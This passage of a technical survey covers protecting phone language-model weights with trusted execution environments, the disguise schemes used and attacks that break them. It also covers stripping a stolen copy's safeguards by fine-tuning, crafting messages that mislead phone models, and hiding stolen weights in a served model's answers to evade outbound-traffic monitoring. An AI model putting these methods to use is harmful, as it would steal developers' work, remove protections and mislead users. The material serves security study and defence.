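CCA can also make physical attacks harder. *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2026) explains that chips with the appropriate hardware must encrypt realm memory and can use a different key for each realm. Android's existing virtual machines would share a key with Android itself, so they don't get the same benefit. Their hypervisor is also a single point of failure, because one mistake in its address tables could let Android read a protected machine's memory.

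In the framework by Abdollahi and colleagues, the realm sends the model's owner a report that proves what software it contains and what firmware the phone is running. The owner sends the weights, over an encrypted connection, only if the report is acceptable. The model's owner can also build an expiry date or a maximum number of answers into the realm's software. Unlike AICore's quota, this limit couldn't be changed by a phone owner with root access, so it could slow down attempts to imitate the model by querying it.

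Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight models in a realm, the largest of them TinyLlama with 1.1 billion weights. The models used at most 22 percent more processor instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine. The tests ran on Arm's simulator because no suitable hardware existed. The simulator doesn't accurately model memory access delays, which mostly limit how fast a language model writes, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a protected model would be.

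The hardware was still missing a year later, so Kuhne and colleagues had to run their 2026 tests on a simulator and an older Arm board. The tests covered tasks such as generating one-time passwords, but not running a language model. A realm would also need safe access to the NPU. *ACAI* (2023) shows how realms could use accelerators without changes to the hardware, but its prototype used a graphics processor and a reconfigurable chip, not a phone's NPU.

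## Hiding the weights while ordinary chips do the arithmetic

If a phone's NPU can't work inside the TEE, the TEE can still use it by giving it disguised weights. The TEE alters each table of weights in a secret way and places the disguised table in ordinary memory. The NPU or a graphics processor (GPU) multiplies with the disguised table, and the TEE corrects the result. An attacker with root access can read the ordinary memory but finds only disguised tables.

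Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Game of Arrows* that multiplications with weight tables make up about two thirds of a language model's computation. Comparing tokens with one another takes another quarter, and the accelerator can do this too. The TEE does the remaining computation, which is less than 8 percent of the total.

The TEE has to keep the corrected results secret too. An attacker who knew enough inputs and their corrected results could calculate the weights by solving a system of linear equations. Some designs therefore also add random noise to each input before it leaves the TEE.

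### A mask that costs too much to remove

The obvious disguise is to add a large random number to every weight. If R is the table of random numbers and X the input, the accelerator calculates X(W + R) and the TEE subtracts XR:

X(W + R) − XR = XW.

The result is exactly right, and the disguised table reveals practically nothing about W. But the TEE has to calculate XR, and R is as large as W. For a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, that takes 4.2 million multiplications per token, as many as XW. Zhou and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose, because the TEE could have calculated XW directly with as much computation. R would also need at least as much secure memory as the weights.

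The TEE can't calculate XR in advance, because X depends on the prompt. Some designs add noise to the inputs. This noise doesn't depend on the prompt, so the TEE can prepare the correction for it beforehand. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes weaknesses in precomputed noise.

If the accelerator calculated XR instead, it would need R, and the attacker could read that too. ShadowNet, a 2023 scheme for image models, leaves part of this risk in place. According to *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), ShadowNet creates a set of random columns, adds one of them to each column of weights, shuffles the masked and random columns together, and sends them to the GPU. An attacker doesn't know which are which, but can subtract columns from one another and look for results that resemble a known model.

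### Four cheap disguises

Practical schemes use disguises with enough structure that the TEE can undo them with little computation. Zhou and colleagues identified four such disguises in earlier work. The table shows how many multiplications or divisions the TEE needs to undo each disguise for one token, again for a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns.

| Disguise | What the TEE does to the weights | Operations to undo it |
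| --- | --- | --- |
| Full random mask R | Adds a random number to every weight | 4.2 million |
| Sparse mask S | Adds random numbers to a few weights, here 1 percent | 42,000 |
| Low-rank mask L | Adds multiples of a few secret columns, here one, to all columns | 4,096 |
| Column scaling D | Multiplies each column by its own secret number | 2,048 |
| Column permutation P | Shuffles the columns | None |

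A scheme can combine these disguises in any order, but the result always has the form

disguised table = (W + S + L)DP.

For example, shuffling the columns and then scaling them gives the same table as scaling them first, with the factors reordered, and then shuffling. Two low-rank masks add up to another low-rank mask. An attack on the combined form therefore works against every low-overhead scheme, existing or future, built from these four disguises.

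| Scheme | Disguised table |
| --- | --- |
| SOTER (2022) | WD |
| TransLinkGuard (2024) | WP |
| TSQP (2025) | WD |
| LoRO (2025) | W + L |
| ArrowCloak (2025) | (W + L)DP |

SOTER multiplies a whole table by one secret number, which it changes from time to time, and keeps some tables entirely in the TEE. TransLinkGuard uses a different shuffle for each layer. TSQP is made for quantized models. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the accelerator works with 8-bit whole numbers while the TEE keeps the scales needed to convert them back to actual values.

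Most of the other schemes work poorly with quantization, an objection the TZ-LLM paper adopts from the TSQP paper. A low-rank mask changes every weight by a different amount, so a weight that had only four possible values no longer fits into 2 bits. If the disguised weights need 16 bits, the disguise cancels the memory and time that quantization saved. Shuffling and scaling whole columns avoid this problem.

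### Column directions survive

A column of weights is a list of numbers, so it has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Scaling a column changes only its length, and shuffling the columns changes only their order. Fine-tuning a public model changes the directions very little, because the new model still needs the general abilities of the old one. An attacker can therefore recognize the disguised columns by comparing their directions with those of the public model's columns.

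Suppose the private table has the columns (3, 4) and (1, 0). The TEE multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them, so the attacker sees (5, 0) and (6, 8). The public model has the slightly different columns (2.9, 4.1) and (1, 0.1). The attacker compares directions by their cosine,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

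| Exposed column | Cosine with (2.9, 4.1) | Cosine with (1, 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 0) | 0.58 | 0.995 |
| (6, 8) | 0.9996 | 0.68 |

The exposed columns have clearly swapped places. To undo the scaling, the attacker gives each column the length of its public counterpart, which turns (6, 8) into (3.01, 4.02) and (5, 0) into (1.005, 0). The resulting table is closer to the private table than the public one is, because its columns point in exactly the same directions as the private columns. The attacker has recovered most of what the developer's fine-tuning added.

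Real columns are even easier to tell apart, because two unrelated lists of hundreds of numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular. Wang, Dong and colleagues compared fine-tuned columns with the public columns they came from and found an average cosine of 0.9994, while the most similar wrong column had a cosine of 0.20.

### ArrowMatch and the mask meant to stop it

Wang, Dong and colleagues presented this attack, called ArrowMatch, in August 2025. After matching the columns and estimating their lengths, it briefly trains the surrogate on a small set of answers from the original model. They tested it against SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ShadowNet and a shuffling scheme called Tempo. On average, the surrogates were 1.67 times as accurate as ones trained from the public model and the same answers without the disguised weights, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker who could read the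 real weights.

The attack still reached 1.64 times against TSQP, which should have been harder to attack because its developer trains the private model to differ from the public one. Making the two models too different, however, makes the private model worse.

The researchers also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a low-rank mask to change the directions. It combines all the columns of a table into one secret vector v, and turns each column wᵢ into

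pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

with secret numbers pᵢ and qᵢ, before shuffling. The TEE only has to calculate Xv once and subtract the right multiple from each column of the result. Against this disguise, ArrowMatch did only 1.10 times as well as an attacker without the disguised weights.

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that broke earlier schemes, also using public models, and proposes a similar defense based on a low-rank mask. It reports a stealing accuracy of 0.94 times the baseline, which is presumably the accuracy of an attacker without the disguised weights. The scheme made the model 1.49 times slower, compared with 112 times for running it entirely in the TEE.

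### Removing the shared mask

ArrowCloak lasted about a year before Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke it in August. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, described in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, exploits the fact that ArrowCloak gives every column a multiple of the same vector.

If the private columns are (3, 4, 1) and (1, 0, 2), and the TEE adds 100 times (0, 0, 1) to the first and −50 times (0, 0, 1) to the second, the exposed columns are (3, 4, 101) and (1, 0, −48). An attacker who ignores the third number gets (3, 4) and (1, 0), whose directions are easy to match.

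In a real table the secret vector v can point in any direction, so the attacker first has to find that direction. This is easy because v is the sum of many columns and therefore much longer than any one of them. The exposed columns differ from one another mainly along v, and a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction in which they vary most. In the three models the researchers examined, this direction was never more than 0.032 degrees from that of v. The attack removes the part of each exposed and public column that lies along this direction, matches what remains, and then estimates how much of the mask each exposed column contained.

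ArrowRevelio correctly matched at least 99.92 percent of the columns in six tests. Three rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of test inputs. The attack needed no answers from the original model and took 11.5 seconds for BERT, an older language model with 110 million weights.

ArrowCloak also came with an argument that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies and which involves solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues wrote the relation between the public and disguised weights as such equations, with the changes from fine-tuning as the errors. But a problem in this form can still be easy, just as 6 is easy to factor. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues point out that a proof would have to go the other way and show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak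 can also solve Learning with Errors. The errors would also have to be independent of the other numbers in the equations, and here they all depend on the private weights.

Using more secret vectors makes the attack less effective, but the TEE has to do more work to correct the results. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues measured this with a version of BERT that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The last column compares the amount of arithmetic needed for the correction with the amount needed to do all the multiplications in the TEE.

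| Secret vectors | Answers that match the original | Cost of the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.5 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 64 | 95.5 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 256 | 74.4 percent | 50 percent |
| 512 | 48.1 percent | 100 percent |

With two possible answers, 48.1 percent is no better than guessing. The mask therefore stops the attack completely only when it adds as much overhead as the full random mask.

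### When new keys help the attacker

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, a more general attack that targets the full combination (W + S + L)DP. It exploits the regular changes that SOTER, LoRO and ArrowCloak make to their secret numbers. These changes were meant to make the schemes safer, but each one produces another disguised copy of the same weights, and the attacker can compare the copies.

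First, the attack finds which columns in two copies come from the same original column. Suppose each low-rank mask uses two secret vectors, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each copy. If both sets contain the same 32 original columns, the 64 exposed columns are all combinations of 36 vectors: the 32 originals and four mask vectors. If some of the originals differ, more vectors are needed. The attacker swaps columns until the count drops to 36, then matches individual columns with the same kind of test.

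With four copies in the same order, the attack can calculate the low-rank masks and subtract them. It then uses the public model for the first time, to restore the original order, estimate the scales and find the few weights that the sparse mask changed. It replaces those weights with their public values and finishes with a short training run on at most 1 percent of the task data. In three runs on BERT, each of these steps was at least 99 percent accurate.

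The main experiment covered ten combinations of model and task. Surrogates built without the disguised weights averaged 62.5 percent accuracy, while those built with full access to the real weights averaged 91.1 percent. Surrogates built with Collapse averaged 90.0 to 90.6 percent against TransLinkGuard, TSQP, LoRO, ArrowCloak, a sparse-mask scheme called NNSplitter and the full combination. The researchers ran each test only once, but chance is an unlikely explanation because no Collapse surrogate was more than 3 points below the one with full access.

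### An extended scheme with an easy test

Zhou and colleagues then added two disguises of their own. One replaces each column with a mixture of two columns. The other also mixes and shuffles the rows, and changes the input to match so that the result stays correct. Mixing columns alone would probably not be enough, because an equal mixture of two perpendicular columns of the same length still has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Mixing the rows makes the weights much harder to compare directly with the public model's.

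Against this extended scheme, Collapse averaged only 62.2 percent across nine of the ten combinations. Surrogates without the disguised weights averaged 62.4 percent on the same nine, so the disguised weights did not help the attacker on average. They still helped on two tasks with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, where the attack beat the surrogate without disguised weights by 9 and 16 points. On other tasks the attack did much worse than that surrogate, because the disguised weights were a harmful starting point. A sensible attacker would try both methods and keep the better surrogate, which would give an average of 65.6 percent.

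The researchers also used the same attack as before, which relies on properties that the new disguises remove. They acknowledge this, leave attacks adapted to the new disguises for future work, and don't claim that the scheme is secure. ArrowCloak also looked strong when its designers tested it against the attack it was built to stop.

### The cost of going back and forth

Splitting the work between the TEE and an accelerator is also slow because moving data and correcting the results take much longer than the accelerator's calculation. The prototype by Zhou and colleagues needed 903 milliseconds to process 768 tokens in a single layer of BERT with the extended scheme. The GPU's calculation took only 5 milliseconds, while moving data took 312 and correcting the results took 447. Part of the delay arises because the prototype runs Python inside the TEE and sends data over a network-style connection.

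Wang, Dong and colleagues got better results with Intel's SGX. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak and 23.3 seconds when run entirely inside the TEE, but that TEE had no accelerator. With TZ-LLM, which lets the secure world use the NPU, the first token took at most 28 percent longer on average than with an unprotected model. The hardware was different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a phone maker who can move the NPU into the TEE has little reason to disguise the weights.

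The NPU also speeds up generating text much less than reading a prompt. On the board that Wang, Shi and colleagues used, Llama-3-8B generated text only 1.3 times faster on the NPU than on the ordinary processor cores. A split design would have to pass data back and forth at least four times in each of the model's 32 layers, or 128 times per token, which could easily cancel out that speedup. However, disguised weights can stay in ordinary memory, so they might still be useful on a phone with very little secure memory.

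*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and proposes another scheme.

### Keeping only the private weights inside

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) never gives the accelerator any private weights, so it doesn't need to disguise them. Some earlier designs tried to do this by training a complete model, then moving its most sensitive layers or weights into the TEE and leaving the rest outside in readable form. Li and colleagues tested five such designs against an attacker who had public models. The attacker's surrogate models were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as when the whole model was in the TEE, compared with 4.57 times when there was no protection. Fine-tuning had spread the private information over the entire model, so no part was safe to leave outside.

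TEESlice divides the model before training. The accelerator runs an unmodified public model, and the TEE runs small extra pieces, called slices, which are the only parts the developer trains on private data. The method starts with fairly large slices, then removes as many as it can without losing too much accuracy. For language models, the slices are low-rank adapters.

An attacker who reads the accelerator's memory finds a model that anyone can download. In the researchers' tests, attacks were no more successful than if the whole model had been in the TEE, even though the TEE did only about a tenth of the computation. The finished models were about as accurate as ones trained in the usual way.

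This suits an app developer who adapts an open model. Adapters are far smaller than the tables they modify, so they need much less secure memory than the whole model would. But the TEE and the accelerator still have to exchange data throughout the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AegisGuard* that putting every adapter in the TEE caused too much delay, so they protected only those that seemed most useful to a thief. The developer then has the same problem as in the earlier designs, which is judging which private weights are safe to expose.

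TEESlice doesn't help a company that wants to protect the whole model. If the company never published the base model, all of the weights are private, so it can't leave any of them outside the trusted execution environment.

### How well the tests represent a phone

Nearly all of the models in these experiments were classifiers, which decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another or which of 100 objects a picture shows. Small errors in the weights rarely change such an answer, but they can accumulate when a model writes a long text. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar effect with an image generator that draws emoji. Their attack matched practically every column, and the rebuilt model drew the same main subjects as the original, but accessories, backgrounds and outlines differed. Nobody seems to have tested these attacks on a conversational model.

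The largest model had 1.5 billion weights, about half as many as Apple's smaller phone model. Size is unlikely to protect a model, because the attacks handle each table separately. The running time of ArrowRevelio's slowest step grows with the cube of the number of columns, so a table with 2,048 columns would take about 19 times as long as one with 768. Since all of BERT's tables together took 11.5 seconds, a phone model might take minutes or perhaps hours. In theory, the shared mask is also easier to find in wider tables.

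An attacker who has the phone can easily get the task data. One percent of the largest text dataset in the Collapse experiments is about 3,900 examples, which the attacker can have the model label in a few hours. It is less clear what data would be enough for a general assistant, but ArrowRevelio needs none.

### Models with and without a public base

The most important assumption is that the attacker has the model the private one started from. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an openly published language model. With the correct starting model, their attack matched every column and the surrogate was 91.1 percent accurate. When they instead used a model with the same architecture that someone else had trained from scratch, the attack matched 0.09 percent of the columns, and accuracy fell to 51.8 percent on a task with two possible answers.

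A distilled model's starting weights matter more than its teacher for whether its columns are recognizable. If a student starts from random weights and learns from Gemma's answers, its columns don't particularly resemble Gemma's. But a student that starts as a copy of Gemma would probably keep recognizable columns even if it learned from a different teacher.

Apple has not released the base of its current phone models, so the published attacks would fail at the step where they need a public model. Wang, Dong and colleagues concede that even the simpler schemes may be good enough for a model trained from scratch. But the first two steps of Collapse work without a public model. They give the attacker every column apart from the sparse mask, but in an unknown order and at unknown scales. For a table with 2,048 columns, the attacker then has to find one ordering and 2,048 scale factors instead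 of 4.2 million weights. No one seems to have shown how to find them without a public model, or that doing so is difficult.

A secret base model can also leak. If the maker trained the new version from an older one, an attacker could copy the old weights from a less protected device, such as a Mac, and use them as the reference.

If a model was built on an open one, the attacker can download the reference. This applies to an app developer's fine-tuned Llama or Qwen, and probably to version 4 of Gemini Nano if Google only adapted Gemma 4's weights. Storing the weights in 2 bits wouldn't hide the connection. If a column's weights follow a normal distribution, rounding them to the four best evenly spaced values leaves a cosine of about 0.94 with the original, compared with typically around 0.02 for an unrelated column of 2,048 numbers. Quantization-aware training would move the weights somewhat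 further, but the columns would still match unless it changed them drastically.

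## What extracted weights are worth and what they allow

Open models help an attacker recover disguised weights, but they also make those weights less valuable. If a phone's language model is similar to one that anyone can download, extracting it takes a lot of work for a small improvement. Extracted weights have other uses, though, such as removing the model's safeguards or finding inputs that mislead it.

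### Free models of the same size

Version 4 of Gemini Nano is the clearest case, because Google publishes its base model, Gemma 4, under an Apache licence (McCullough, 2026, *Gemma 4*). The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, even commercially. Google has also done much of the work of fitting the open models onto phones. In June 2026 it released versions of Gemma 4 compressed with quantization-aware training (Lacombe and Sanseviero, 2026, *Gemma 4 QAT models*). A month later it announced a version of the smaller model, E2B, for the accelerator in Pixel phones (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*).

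Someone who stole Nano 4 would gain only what Google added for Android. McCullough says that Nano 4 is up to four times faster than the previous Nano and uses up to 60 percent less battery, but these figures don't compare it with Gemma 4, and much of the improvement may come from the software that runs the model. The weights alone wouldn't give another phone Google's features either. According to Li (2026) in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, Google's set of AI features for Android, Gemini Intelligence, requires at least Nano 3, but it presumably also needs Google's software. People had downloaded Gemma models more than a billion times by August 2026, according to Farabet and Lacombe (2026) in *Inside the Gemmaverse*. That number includes larger models and repeated downloads.

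Apple's models have no public counterpart, so a thief would have to compare their quality with that of open models. In Apple's own 2025 tests, its 3-billion-parameter phone model did slightly better than Qwen-2.5-3B and came close to Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, according to The Decoder's *Apple's new AI benchmarks show its models still lag behind leaders*. Open models have improved a lot since then. In Google's own tests, reported in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), E2B roughly matched Gemma 3 27B, which has about ten times as many parameters and is much stronger than Gemma-3-4B.

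Apple's phone models have improved too, but Apple has compared them only with its own older models. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists benchmark performance among the things Apple hasn't disclosed, so it's unclear whether AFM 3 Core is better or worse than E2B. There is little independent evidence, but the mathematics test, in which Core Advanced came last of four, doesn't suggest that Apple is far ahead.

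A thief also saves less computation than one might expect. At roughly six operations per weight for each token, training 3 billion weights on 14 trillion tokens takes

6 × 3 billion × 14 trillion = 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

A data-centre GPU that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about 175,000 hours for this. At an assumed rent of 2.50 dollars per hour, that would cost about 440,000 dollars. The estimate leaves out the staff, the data, the teacher model and the failed experiments, which presumably cost far more. Extracting the weights gives someone the benefit of all that work, but so does downloading Gemma.

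### What a free download doesn't include

A stolen model may still contain something no open model has. Apple says it trained its models partly on data it licensed or bought from other companies and on data from dedicated studies. It also trained its phone models using the outputs of Gemini's frontier models. A competitor can pay for Gemini's answers too, but Google's terms for developers forbid using them to build competing models.

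Speech is probably the best example. In Apple's tests, listeners rated Core Advanced's conversational speech 4.24 out of 5 and that of the system it replaced 3.82. A company that sells audiobooks or voice assistants might find these voices more useful than the model's ability to summarize emails. But Apple didn't compare them with open speech models, so it is hard to say how much a thief would gain.

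Apple also specializes its models with adapters. Simon found that the Mac loads the base model together with an adapter when another company's app uses Core Advanced. The adapter made for this purpose has 28.7 mebibytes of changeable weights. At 16 bits each, that would be about 15 million weights, less than a thousandth of the model's 20 billion. Apple's catalogue lists a draft model for each of 135 uses, and Simon assumes that Apple tunes each of its own features with a small adapter. Such an adapter contains a lot of specialized work in a small file, but a thief would also need the matching base model to use it.

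Core Advanced also uses unusually little working memory for a model of its size. To get the same benefit, a thief would have to write software that loads the right experts from flash at the right time, or copy Apple's.

App developers probably have the most to lose. Suppose a manufacturer fine-tunes an open model on ten years of its private repair records so that technicians can diagnose machines offline. Anyone can download the base model, but a competitor who extracts the fine-tuned weights also gets much of the benefit of those records without seeing them.

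### Running a copy without its safeguards

Part of the protection against harmful requests on Apple devices is outside the main model. Simon found that a separate process on the Mac holds two safety models with 300 million parameters each, one a classifier and the other a guard for images. The system log also mentions a text sanitizer, a list of forbidden output tokens and a configuration for checking outputs. Simon inferred what these parts do mainly from their names. Someone who copies only the main model and runs it with other software runs it without any of them.

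The copy would still refuse some requests, because Apple also trains the main model to handle sensitive content, and the weights retain the effects of that training. But anyone who has the weights can train them further. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the customer's data and test the resulting model, but it can't do either when someone fine-tunes a copy on their own computer.

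The harm an unrestricted copy could do depends on the model's abilities, which are modest at this size. Anyone can also download an open model about as capable, run it without filters and fine-tune it, so a stolen phone model adds little for someone who wants an unrestricted one. That would change if phone makers shipped models with dangerous abilities that no open model had.

### Misleading every phone with the same weights

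Extracted weights can also help an attacker harm other people who own the same kind of phone. AI models on phones often process text written by strangers, for example when summarizing a message or web page. A carefully worded message might make the model leave out a warning or follow instructions hidden in the text. An attacker can look for such wording by trial and error through the official interface. With the weights, the attacker can calculate how changes to the input affect the answer and search much faster on a rented computer.

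Phones with the same version of a model have nearly the same weights, so a message that misleads the model on one phone will often mislead it on others. This makes reading the weights more dangerous in one respect than altering them. The 16-byte change to one of Apple's small models required control of the device running it, but a misleading message only has to be sent to the target. Such a message may not work everywhere, because each feature can add its own instructions and adapter, and a safety model may catch the message first.

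An attacker may not need the exact weights to find inputs that mislead a model. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which a copy trained to imitate a model had similar weaknesses to the original when given misleading inputs. An attacker targeting Nano 4 could practise on Gemma 4, though nobody seems to have published how often an input that misleads one also misleads the other.

Extracting a safety model may do more harm than extracting the language model it protects. A thief can use an open model in place of a general assistant, but no open model shows exactly which requests a particular phone's filter misses. The nudity detector that Guyomard and colleagues copied from a Pixel 6 is such a filter, and anyone who has it can test pictures against it in private. Because Apple's safety models run separately, Apple can replace them without changing the main model, which should help it react quickly.

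### What a student reveals about its teacher

A phone model does not contain its teacher's weights and is far too small to hold them. Core Advanced takes up 5 gigabytes. Google doesn't publish the size of Gemini's frontier models, but a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each would fill 1,000 gigabytes, 200 times as much. Anything that leaks from the teacher will be some of its behaviour or some of the text it memorized.

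Weaknesses in a phone model may also exist in the server model. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested three pairs of open models and found that attacks on a student's safety training worked better against the teacher after distillation, although distilling within one model family barely made the models more similar. Apple says its phone and server models shared an initial foundation, so they may already be about as similar as distillation could make them. Nobody seems to have tested whether attacks developed on Apple's or Google's phone models also work on their server models. The companies can protect the server models with additional filters that an attacker can't inspect.

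### Memorized text

Language models memorize some of their training text, and an attacker can sometimes extract it with the right prompts. If a teacher memorized private documents and can recite them, a student trained on its outputs might pass them on. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) makes this argument about companies that train on a competitor's answers. The risk is greater if the student trains directly on text the teacher wrote.

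But a student may see a passage without memorizing it. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how much students memorize. They fine-tuned a teacher on a million passages of web text, then trained two copies of a smaller model on the same passages, one to match the teacher's probabilities and the other in the ordinary way. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 50 exactly. The table shows the percentage of passages each model memorized.

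| Model family | Teacher | Distilled student | Small model with ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-2 | 8.90 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-3 | 3.45 | 0.26 | 0.86 |

The distilled students memorized less than half as much as small models with ordinary training. Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the different training targets. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give the real next word a high probability even where the model can't predict that word from the context. A distilled student that can't match its teacher's high probability for a word can spread probability more evenly across the possible words.

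The Pythia teacher also memorized 1,955 passages that the small model with ordinary training did not. The student reproduced only 18 of them, or 0.9 percent, although the paper's introduction gives 2 percent. When the researchers instead trained the student on text written by the teacher, it memorized about as many passages in total, but 50 of them were passages the teacher had memorized and the ordinary small model had not, nearly three times the earlier 18. This matters for Apple's phone models because the "outputs" they learned from may have been written answers.

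These figures don't measure leakage from the teacher alone, because the student trained on the same passages. Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a phone model whose teacher has seen private text. The researchers removed all 706 passages that the Pythia student had memorized, then distilled a new student from the same teacher, which had trained on those passages. The new student memorized four passages, none of them among the 706. Evidently, the teacher's probabilities alone pass on very little of a text that the student never sees.

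*From Teacher to Student* (2025) compared several kinds of distillation with ordinary fine-tuning and also found that distillation can reduce memorization. But Borkar and colleagues mention earlier work on translation models, in which students trained on a teacher's translations typically inherited what the teacher had memorized. The risk therefore depends on the task and the form of distillation.

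Memorization also depends on the text. Of the 706 passages the student memorized, both the teacher and the ordinary small model had also memorized 676. These passages were unusually predictable and easy to compress, as repetitive or standard text is, and such text is less likely to be secret. Borkar and colleagues could predict which passages a student would memorize by measuring how well the text compresses and how predictable it is to the teacher. However, Zhao and colleagues warn that low averages can hide a higher risk for rare or unusually formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers. A maker that wants to be sure has to search for such details before training.

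### Using the stolen model as a teacher

A thief could also use the stolen model to train another one. Running the weights on fast computers gives the thief all the model's output probabilities for as much text as needed, without the limit that a phone's slow speed places on imitating the model through queries.

A model trained on a stolen phone model's outputs would be a student of a student. In the formula by Busbridge and colleagues, a student's loss is the teacher's loss plus an imitation gap, so every further step adds to the loss. Anything the phone model failed to learn from Gemini would also be missing from the third model. The formula isn't a strict limit for every kind of training, and Zhao and colleagues cite an imitation attack in which students outperformed their teachers. But a thief who wants a general teacher can get a better one for free. Gemma 4 31B has about ten times as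 many weights as AFM 3 Core. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, it was the highest-rated open dense model on Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. A stolen phone model would be useful as a teacher mainly for specialized skills such as Apple's voices.

### Slowing theft from a data centre

The teacher's own weights are in a data centre, where the operator can limit how much data leaves. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an attacker who has already broken into a server and can read a model's weights, but can't enter the building and carry them out on a drive. The operator inspects all outgoing traffic and allows only as much as the customers need. The attacker therefore creates many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to them. The theft takes

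T = (M × c) / (E × N × s) days,

where M is the size of the model in bits and c the fraction that remains after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day, N the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s the share of each answer that can hold hidden data.

Brown and colleagues assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. A user of a text service receives about ten pages a day. The formula then gives the following times.

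| What the service sends | Uncompressed | Compressed to 1/32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the operator has a 0.1 percent chance of discovering the attack each day, an attack that takes T days succeeds with probability 0.999ᵀ. For a text service, compression raises this from 0.2 percent to 83 percent. These figures favour the attacker because they assume 200,000 accounts, the most that Brown and colleagues think could go unnoticed. With 2,000 accounts, every time in the table would be a hundred times longer. The type of service can matter more than compression in the table. An operator that separates the servers holding the weights from those that produce video can keep the lower limit of a text service.

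### How small a thief can make a model

A company that compresses a model for its own use needs weights that decompress quickly so the model runs efficiently. A thief can accept slow decompression and repair the damage from compression with further training. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with the nearest entries from a short list, did the same with the remaining errors, and trained the restored model further. They tested the results on MMLU.

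| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | original | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | original | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. The larger one lost 22 points at 1.52 bits, probably in part because its repair training used 50 million tokens instead of a billion.

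The paper's claim of 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" goes too far. Going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is a 14-fold reduction, and even that did more damage than the MMLU score suggests. The small model's loss on web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the typical probability it gave to the right next token fell by about a third. At 0.58 bits per weight, close to the 32-fold compression in the estimate of theft times, it lost 8 points on MMLU. The paper also suggests 160-fold compression for a 70-billion-weight model, based only on how close the restored weights stayed to the originals. Brown and colleagues didn't test what that model could still do.

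Under the same assumptions, stealing the weights from a text service with 14-fold compression would take 431 days and succeed 65 percent of the time. Compression therefore weakens the limit on outgoing data considerably, even if the extreme figures are wrong.

Brown and colleagues also tried to stop the attacker from compressing the weights or putting the pieces together. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. They also considered changing the form of the weights regularly, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. An attacker can convert the pieces back into a common form, which the researchers found easy for a single layer but much harder for a whole model at once.

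The maker of a phone model has already compressed it, so three billion weights at 2 bits each take up 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Even under the data-centre limit for text, 4.8 billion bits per day, an attacker could send out the whole model in 30 hours. A phone's owner doesn't need the maker's network and, once the weights are readable, can copy them over a cable in less than a minute. The limit on a server gives its operator time to notice a break-in, but nobody is monitoring the cable between an owner's phone and laptop.

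### Recognizing a stolen copy

An owner who suspects that a model is a copy can check it for a fingerprint, which is a pattern the original has without anyone adding it, or a watermark, which the owner added on purpose. The weights make a good fingerprint because fine-tuning hardly changes the directions of their columns. The similarity that helps an attacker undo a disguise also lets an owner recognize a copy, even if the thief has shuffled or scaled the columns.

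The owner needs the suspect's weights for this comparison, and they are hard to get if the suspect runs the model on a private server. A model trained by imitation has new weights and won't match. Any legitimate descendant of Gemma 4 will also resemble Nano 4, so Google would have to show that the suspicious model resembles Nano 4 more closely than it resembles Gemma 4.

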